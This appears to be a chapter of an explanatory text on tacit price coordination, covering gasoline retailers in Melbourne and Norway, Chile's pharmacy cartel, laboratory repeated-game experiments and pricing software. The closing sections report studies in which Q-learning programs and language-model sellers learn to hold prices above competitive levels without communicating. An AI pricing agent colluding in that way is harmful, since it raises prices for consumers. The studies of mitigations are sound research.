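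### Bargaining through price wars in Melbourne

Once firms can raise prices together, they may disagree about how to share the gain. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes a five-year transition in which gasoline retailers used their prices to make offers and counteroffers over profit shares. According to *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, UNSW BusinessThink's report on a talk by Byrne, the market was Melbourne and the data cover 2007 to 2013.

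*Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) presents a case study of the retailers there, who could follow each other's prices almost in real time through a private platform, Informed Sources. They could also change prices during the day, so, unlike Perth's retailers, they could bargain over when each would raise its price. Coles and BP raised their prices first, and Woolworths followed some hours later. The customers Woolworths took from them while it was cheaper compensated it for going along with the increase.

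Woolworths kept trying to lengthen the delay, and the leaders resisted. In one dispute, a leading retailer priced below wholesale cost for four straight weeks. The weekly jump drifted from Wednesday through the rest of the week to Monday, in what Byrne called "18 months of chaos."

These wars punished a rival, as price wars do in the theory of repeated games, but they also conveyed information. In Byrne's interpretation, quoted by UNSW BusinessThink, a leader used a war to signal that it would not accept two more hours of delay. Most of the bromine makers' price wars also arose from bargaining.

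After three years without a settlement, the leaders began raising prices at a few stations first, waiting for rivals to match them, and spreading the rest of the increase over several days. A rival then gained little by waiting longer to match, because margins at the bottom of the cycle stayed close to zero. *Negotiating Coordination* reports that margins eventually rose by 30 percent.

The Australian competition authority took Informed Sources to court in 2014, alleging that the platform had helped retailers avoid competing. The parties settled in December 2015. The Melbourne retailers did not need to phone each other, but they shared prices through a private platform, which goes beyond watching a rival's sign. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Perth's of what firms can achieve by observation alone.

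### The size of the leader

Norwegian gas stations can change their prices whenever they like and do not have to report these prices to a public website. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) covers nearly all of the stations from 2004 to 2017, with each price change recorded to the minute. Four national chains had more than 90 percent of the market.

Prices in Norway also followed a weekly cycle, but at first they jumped on different days. Then the largest chain, which had about 30 percent of the market, began raising its prices every Monday. The others followed within hours from the first week, and the chain led the Monday jumps for 13 years. Yet the switch to regular Monday increases had no substantial effect on margins, so a shared pattern does not by itself mean that firms are competing less.

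The gain came from adding a second jump each week, which was much harder. The largest chain tried Thursday jumps at the same time as Monday jumps and gave up after several failures. For about four years, all four national chains made irregular attempts on Thursdays or Fridays, and 65 percent failed because at least one rival did not follow. Attempts were more frequent and more successful when one chain led regularly.

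In late 2008, one of the chains took over stations from another, and its market share grew from about 23 to almost 29 percent. A few months later, it began leading a price jump every Thursday. Its rivals followed every time, and the pattern lasted more than eight years. Margins were 8 to 18 percent higher than in the earlier years, when attempts at price jumps were irregular.

Tveito estimates that a chain leading a second jump lost only about 0.6 percent in market share, while a successful jump could raise margins for the rest of the week by 41 percent. Because the leader risked so little, the many failures seem to have come mainly from confusion about who should lead and when. After the takeover, the two largest chains each led on their own day, which also split the losses from leading between them.

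The takeover made the chains less equal in size without reducing their number. Firms of unequal size usually need more patience to sustain restraint, but this takeover seems to have made restraint easier to start. Byrne and de Roos draw the same lesson from BP's role in Perth and warn that a merger creating a dominant firm may help rivals coordinate.

Harrington and Zhao find a similar tension but reach a different conclusion about who leads. In one of their examples, two sellers of identical goods would divide the profit from restraint unevenly. With a 70 to 30 split and a δ of 0.8, the chance that at least one seller leads in a given round is 60 percent if both are patient, compared with 57 percent for an even split. But the uneven split makes restraint harder to maintain.

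In that example, the smaller firm leads with a probability of 49 percent per round and the larger one with 21 percent. The larger firm has more to gain from starting, so it is willing to wait only if its rival is likely to lead. But in Perth and Norway, the large chains led. The model leaves out two advantages that large chains have. Many rivals notice what a large chain does, and it can lead with a fraction of its stations.

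### Chile's pharmacies

Leading a price increase is riskier during a price war. In Chile, the pharmacy chains Cruz Verde, FASA and Salcobrand together made about 92 percent of pharmacy sales. In late 2006 they began cutting the prices of popular medicines, eventually below cost, to attract customers who would also buy other things. FASA tried to raise its prices by 7 or 8 percent in July and August 2007, but according to testimony quoted in *Gradually Rebuilding a Relationship* (Alé Chilet, 2017), it lost sales and had to reverse the increase.

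In August 2007, Cruz Verde launched advertisements that compared its prices with FASA's, and the price war intensified. On November 6, at FASA's request, a court ordered Cruz Verde to stop the campaign. A month later, the chains began to raise prices together, and within four months they had raised the prices of more than 200 medicines.

The three chains raised each price in turn, usually with Salcobrand first and the other two following within days. If a rival did not follow, the leader typically went back to its old price. This resembles price leadership in gasoline, but the chains also used drug manufacturers to pass messages about prices and dates. Chile's competition tribunal found that Cruz Verde and Salcobrand had colluded on at least 206 medicines. FASA had already settled with the competition authority.

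Raising all the prices at once would have brought in more money sooner. Alé Chilet argues that the chains raised them gradually because they did not trust each other. They started with medicines whose buyers were less likely to switch to another chain, so that the chain that raised a price first would lose less if its rivals did not follow. They also checked each other's prices less intensively as more increases succeeded, which suggests growing trust. A FASA executive testified that mistrust was still strong in January 2008, especially toward Cruz Verde.

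*Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (Hao, 2026) attributes the switch mainly to the ban on the advertisements. A chain that could no longer advertise its low prices won fewer customers by cutting them, so the price war was no longer profitable. The ban was also a public event with a known date, and Hao argues that it led all three chains to expect rivals to match a price increase, so it could have served as a focal point. On this account, the first joint increase came a month after the ban mainly because the chains and manufacturers needed time to organize, not to build trust.

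Hao's later paper, *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026), gives learning a larger role. It counts 42 failed attempts to raise the price of a medicine between the ban and the first success on December 9. Salcobrand started 39 of them. If the ban made the chains expect rivals to match their increases, it did not do so right away. Raising a price first also remained costly after the ban. If rivals did not match a typical increase, the chain would have lost an estimated 9.8 percent of its sales of that medicine over two weeks, only slightly less than the 12.2 percent before the ban.

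The two papers also differ on how the ban affected customers. In the earlier one, Hao estimated that customers' sensitivity to price fell by more than two thirds. In the later one, their response to ordinary price differences hardly changed, but the extra advantage of being clearly cheaper than the most expensive chain shrank. That advantage raised the odds of a purchase by 23 percent before the ban and by 6.4 percent afterward. Both estimates imply that undercutting became less profitable, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model of demand.

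Hao separates learning that a procedure works from learning whether rivals will keep taking part. The chains first raised prices from about 10 percent below wholesale cost to 22 to 25 percent above it, then raised many medicines further, to 43 to 48 percent above cost. They made the first kind of increase almost twice as fast as the second, allowing for how many medicines were eligible for each. They knew the procedure worked by the time they made the second kind, so the slower pace suggests they doubted whether rivals would follow to the higher prices.

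A model in which a leader's confidence depends on earlier attempts predicts that 68 medicines would reach the higher level, while a model with fixed confidence predicts 106. The actual number was 70. The first model has two more adjustable parameters, which helps it fit the data.

The order of the price increases is weaker evidence that trust grew gradually than it first appears. Hao finds that several traits of the medicines, including how buyers responded to price, explain only about 11 percent of the variation in when a medicine's price first rose. Adding the manufacturer's identity raises this to 64 percent. The chains seem to have raised prices largely one manufacturer at a time, because manufacturers carried the messages. Most plausibly, the ban removed much of the reason to undercut, the manufacturers helped the chains start, and mistrust slowed the chains once they tried to go beyond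 normal margins.

Salcobrand's failed attempts to lead price increases may be more informative about tacit cooperation than the increases that succeeded. After the ban, all three chains could gain from higher prices and had less reason to undercut, yet Salcobrand's repeated attempts failed until manufacturers were coordinating the increases. Some of the failed attempts may not have been purely tacit, since Salcobrand was already asking manufacturers for help. The chains might eventually have succeeded without messages, as the gasoline chains apparently did, but the investigation cannot settle this because it found an explicit cartel.

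Prices alone could not have settled the case either, because the tribunal accepted that they were consistent with both collusion and the chains' argument in court that each had responded independently to a price leader. The tribunal also considered emails and testimony before reaching its decision. In Perth, where Byrne and de Roos had only prices to go on, the argument for tacit cooperation depends on how slowly and unevenly BP's rivals caught on.

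## What people and pricing programs do in controlled markets

Researchers who study real markets often cannot tell what firms stood to gain by cheating, or whether the firms talked to each other. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and the chance of another round, and they know what the players told each other, so they can check whether restraint appears where the theory allows it.

### Games with no known last round

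To create an open horizon, experimenters have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. The chance of another round is δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette used this method with 266 New York University students in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a randomly chosen partner. Both players earned 25 points in a round if neither cooperated. A player who cheated a cooperating partner earned 50, and the partner earned 12. The payoff for mutual cooperation and the value of δ varied between sessions.

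| δ | Points each if both cooperate | Critical δ | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 57% | 85% |

Mutual cooperation was better for both players in all six versions, since it always paid more than 25 points. It was self-enforcing in every version except the one in the top row, where each player could profit by cheating. In that version, students' first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in the earliest games to less than 6 percent after 110 rounds of play, even though both players would have gained from cooperating.

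In the other five versions, cooperation was self-enforcing, but people often did not cooperate. In two of these versions (δ of 1/2 with 40 points, and δ of 3/4 with 32 points), cooperation fell from 31 to 22 percent over the same period. In the remaining three it rose from 47 to 71 percent, though it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. These rates are for individuals. If 61 percent of players cooperate and partners meet at random, both partners start by cooperating in only about 37 percent of pairs.

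A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled data from 15 papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ and 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be self-enforcing, compared with 14 percent when it could not.

The survey also shows that δ affects cooperation more once players have experience. For one set of payoffs, the estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a player's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. Earlier experiments, in which people played only one repeated game, had found that δ made little difference. If managers behave more like beginners, a high δ is a weaker reason to expect a truce between them.

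### The risk of cooperating alone

Players who don't know what their partners will do have to consider c, the profit from holding back alone, even though the critical discount factor doesn't depend on it.

Suppose a firm is choosing between the Grim Strategy, which ends restraint for good after any cheating, and competing from the start. It believes that the rival will use the Grim Strategy with probability p, and will otherwise compete from the start. If the rival is willing to hold back, the firm gains

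G = (a − d)/(1 − δ) − (b − d)

by holding back too, instead of competing from the start. If the rival competes, the firm loses d − c in the first round and nothing after that. Holding back is therefore worth trying if p is at least

(d − c) / (d − c + G).

This probability measures strategic risk. Embrey and colleagues used the same idea for games of known length. In the truckload game, a is 18, b is 20, c is 15 and d is 16. With δ at 0.8, G is 2/0.2 − 4 = 6 and d − c is 1, so a firm should expect to gain from trying restraint if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 1/7, or about 14 percent.

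| δ in the truckload game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the critical discount factor of 0.5, restraint is self-enforcing only in that a firm loses nothing by it if it is certain its rival will also show restraint. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when a firm needs to be no more than 50 percent confident that its rival will cooperate. Cooperation is then worthwhile even for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to use either rule.

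In the five versions of the New York experiment where cooperation could be self-enforcing, ranking the versions by this measure nearly matches their order by cooperation rate. Players needed confidence of 81 and 72 percent in the two versions where cooperation stayed low. In the other three they needed 38, 27 and 16 percent, and cooperation averaged 39, 61 and 85 percent. The margin by which δ exceeds its critical value is a worse predictor. It is larger with a δ of 1/2 and 48 points than with a δ of 3/4 and 40 points, but cooperation was much higher in the second version.

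Hardly anybody cooperated in an experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, an extreme case in the survey. Cooperation was self-enforcing, since δ was 0.75, well above the critical value of 0.5. But a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as each player gained from a round of mutual cooperation, so by the formula a player had to be 80 percent confident that the other would cooperate.

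Across the survey, when cooperation was self-enforcing but not risk dominant, players cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Risk dominance did not guarantee much cooperation either, and players cooperated at high rates only when the confidence they needed was well below 50 percent. By this standard, truckload firms with a δ of 0.55 would probably keep competing, even though restraint would be self-enforcing. Those with a δ of 0.75 need 20 percent confidence, which is between the levels needed in the two most cooperative versions of the New York experiment.

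Chance affects how confident players become. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Two groups with identical payoffs can therefore come to cooperate at different rates because of whom their members happened to meet first.

The survey also finds that people seem to follow three simple rules, which account for most behavior in 15 of 17 treatments: always cheating, the Grim Strategy and Tit-for-Tat. So cooperative players usually punish cheating, as the theory requires, but many apparently use Tit-for-Tat, whose threats are almost never subgame perfect. The experiments give more support to the theory's account of when cooperation can last than to its account of how people would respond to cheating.

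### More sellers, and a chance to talk

In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), groups of two to five participants ran firms that chose quantities. Pairs showed some restraint. Groups of three tended to produce the one-shot Nash quantity, and groups of four or five typically produced that much or more. Comparing output with the one-shot quantity shows which groups reached an outcome that was better for all their members, but not whether a firm in a restrained pair would have gained by cheating.

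Strategic risk probably explains more of this sharp change than the temptation to cheat does. When firms choose quantities, the critical discount factor rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four, so temptation explains little of the change. By contrast, if each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of a firm's rivals hold back is 80 percent with one rival but only 51 percent with three.

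Pairs of firms collude more over time, but larger groups apparently do not. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds and found that pairs slowly became more collusive, as in an earlier experiment. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the one-shot level. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies that found more restraint with fewer firms, but in one of these the difference between two and three firms was not significant when the players were managers.

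Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how talking affects collusion. Their 168 students ran firms that sold identical goods, which cost nothing to produce, to 300 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 100. The firm with the lowest price won every buyer, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared the buyers. Markets had two, four, six or eight firms. In some phases, the students could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Every phase lasted at least 20 rounds, then had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round.

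At a δ of 5/6, Nash reversion can sustain the monopoly price with two or four firms, and only just with six. Eight firms would need a δ of 0.875. The messages were not binding, so they did not change these limits, but talking still raised profits in markets of every size, including those with eight firms. Larger groups found it harder to keep prices up with or without messages. The gain from talking was greatest in medium-sized markets, probably because two firms can manage fairly well without messages, while eight struggle even with them.

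In six markets of four firms each, the students could talk in the first phase but not in the second. The payoffs and the number of rivals stayed the same, and the students went on colluding successfully after the messages stopped. Six markets is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that firms often fail to start restraint they could have maintained. A competition authority that breaks up a cartel's meetings may therefore not bring prices down.

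Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) studied markets where firms choose quantities in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*. They again found that pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when firms could not talk. But the number of firms made no significant difference when they could talk, unlike in the earlier experiment with prices.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

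Companies increasingly leave pricing to software. A Q-learning program, the type economists have studied most, estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates its estimates after each result. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that such programs, competing in simulated markets, consistently learned to charge more than the one-shot equilibrium price without communicating.

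High prices alone show only that the programs earn more than the competitive baseline. The programs may have learned that a price cut starts a price war, or they may have stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting is profitable. Researchers can distinguish the two by making one program cut its price and observing how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues found a punishment of limited length, followed by a gradual return to high prices. This looks more like a temporary price war than Nash reversion, and is evidence that the high prices were at least partly self-enforcing.

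Other researchers have since shown that too little experimenting can produce similar prices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applies a harder test by matching a trained program with the rival that earns the most against it. Some Q-learning programs kept cooperating with such a rival. Programs trained with UCB, a method which favors prices that have earned well or had few trials, often cooperated with their training partner but lost heavily to the best-responding rival. Their high prices benefited both sellers but were not self-enforcing.

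Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the trained pairs relied on credible threats. This need not conflict with the punishments in the earlier study, because a program may respond to a price cut by punishing the undercutter even when that is not in its owner's interest. Such a threat works as long as the owner does not intervene.

Training is slow, however. According to Luo and colleagues, the programs in the 2020 study needed around 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices, which would take more than 4,000 years at one price change a day. Firms can train programs in simulations beforehand, but these programs may at first lose the ability to cooperate when they meet unfamiliar rivals. In earlier tests, they took roughly 40,000 rounds to regain it.

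The 2026 study therefore examines whether firms would choose cooperative programs for a much shorter contest when the rival is also choosing. When the firms had equal costs, every type of program tested had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. When costs differed, sensible choices of program greatly reduced collusion. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived cost differences, but they gave both firms the same kind of program with the same settings, and two independent firms have no particular reason to match in this way.

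In theory, two patient sellers of identical goods can sustain the monopoly price, but these programs seem to have difficulty doing so. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven learning methods ten times. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve UCB had competitive prices. Two UCB programs paired together kept their prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

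### Rules that people choose in advance

Much of the pricing software that online sellers use applies a few rules set by the seller, such as "match the cheapest rival", and does not learn. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had people write such rules for a market with two sellers and 50 rounds. Costs were zero and prices ran from 2 to 10. In each round the cheaper seller sold one unit, with ties broken at random, and the sellers took turns changing their prices. A rule specified a starting price and what to do after winning or losing a sale.

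Everyone knew the game would last 50 rounds, but backward induction did not rule out restraint, because nobody could change a rule during the game and no rule could treat the last round differently. In effect, each seller made one choice, at the start. Hillenbrand and colleagues compared all 67,068 distinct rules and found that any price from 2 to 10 could be a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both sellers start at 10 and always match each other. Each earns 5 a round on average, or 250 in total, compared with 50 if both always charge 2. A seller who undercut by 1 at every turn would win extra sales at first, but the other seller would match each cut until both prices reached 2, and the undercutter would earn a little over 100 in total.

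High prices were thus better for the two sellers and self-enforcing, and the experiment tested what leads people to set them. Average prices rose in most treatments that changed the software's design, for example by adding a warning about price wars. Prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Advice from a language model did not raise them further. People mainly started at higher prices and chose more lenient rules, while prices changed little on average within a game.

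The ready-made rule may have worked partly as a focal point, which lowers strategic risk without changing payoffs. Software companies that give competing sellers the same defaults could have a similar effect.

Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models write the rules instead. Models that reason at length before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, often with tit-for-tat. Models without that ability more often chose undercutting rules, and their prices were low.

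### Language models as sellers

A language model can also set each price itself. It needs only instructions in ordinary language and no training in the particular market, so it avoids the long learning period of a Q-learning program.

Fish and colleagues conducted the first experiments of this kind, using pairs of sellers run by GPT-4. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes and repeats them with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Each product costs 1 to make, the one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. By the formula for Nash reversion, two sellers could sustain the monopoly price with a δ of about 0.39.

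Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the sellers to maximize long-run profit, but they differed in a few sentences that had nothing to do with costs, demand or patience. The first set warned against undermining profitability, while the second pointed out that undercutting can increase sales. Prices ended above the one-shot level with both sets, and many markets with the first came close to monopoly profits. When Garra repeated the experiment, 76 percent of markets with the first set ended above the one-shot price, compared with 29 percent with the second.

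To test whether fear of retaliation kept prices up, Fish and colleagues restarted some markets from an earlier point and replaced a seller's notes to itself with text that expressed worry about a price war. The seller then charged significantly more. Sellers also tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts. Both results are consistent with reward and punishment, but a seller that copied its rival would also produce the second. Neither result shows that cheating would have left a seller worse off.

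Keppo and colleagues, whose pairs of patient agents charged 22 percent more than the one-shot price, also varied the agents' access to past prices and the number of agents. When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, the premium fell to 7 percent, as one would expect if sellers need to see cheating to punish it. The premium was 36 percent with three agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

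The high figure for three agents is odd, since an extra firm should make restraint harder. It may be high partly because the increase is measured from the one-shot price, which is usually lower with more sellers, so the same price counts as a larger increase.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found far more collusion in some groups of four sellers. The market was the same as in Fish and colleagues' experiments except for the number of sellers, which puts the one-shot price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05. Lee took one cheap model from each of four companies and tested 11 combinations of them, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows the results when all four sellers used the same model.

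| Model | Share of the possible gain from one-shot to monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | none |

The GPT sellers lost profits because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they undercut one another. The Claude figure corresponds to all sellers charging about a third more than the one-shot price, three times the increase that Keppo and colleagues found with four agents. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the number of sellers alone is a poor predictor of what language models will do.

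Studies also disagree about markets that mix different pricing programs. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learning program stayed close to competitive prices. A larger and a smaller version of the same language model, however, did almost as well as two equal ones, with the larger one leading. In Lee's experiment, mixing models made no significant difference on average. Markets that included Gemini had higher prices than one would expect from the other models alone, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market.

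Lee's results mostly concern profits relative to the one-shot equilibrium, but they also give a reason to doubt that the high prices were self-enforcing. Under Nash reversion, four sellers in this market could sustain the monopoly price with a δ of about 0.56, but that calculation assumes that cheating always brings retaliation. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Its rivals priced a few cents below it and earned more. The high prices lasted partly because Gemini did not make a small price cut to protect its share, though its owner would have gained from one.

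How a company connects a language model to the market can matter as much as which model it chooses. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, models that saw every past price and set a new one each round could keep prices high even when they sold identical goods. Models that received summaries of their own profits, and set probabilities over a range of prices only once every 25 rounds, moved toward competition when they played against copies of themselves. When sellers with different setups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it. The first then briefly cut its own price to win back sales. Both prices could stay above cost in this cycle, but the cycle was neither steady restraint nor the one-shot equilibrium.

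These findings may soon be out of date. Lee used the cheapest models available, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Reasoning models reached higher prices in the rule-writing experiment, which suggests that stronger models could collude more.

Garra also tested ways to bring prices down. A warning against collusion in the instructions reduced prices but did not remove the excess. Charging the sellers for expected legal damages brought prices close to the one-shot equilibrium. Adding a third seller that entered at random had the strongest effect, which fits the theory, since possible entry leaves firms with less to lose from a price war. But the models then priced below the one-shot equilibrium for a market with such an entrant, which is lower than short-run profit alone would justify. The weaker incentive for restraint therefore does not fully explain the drop.
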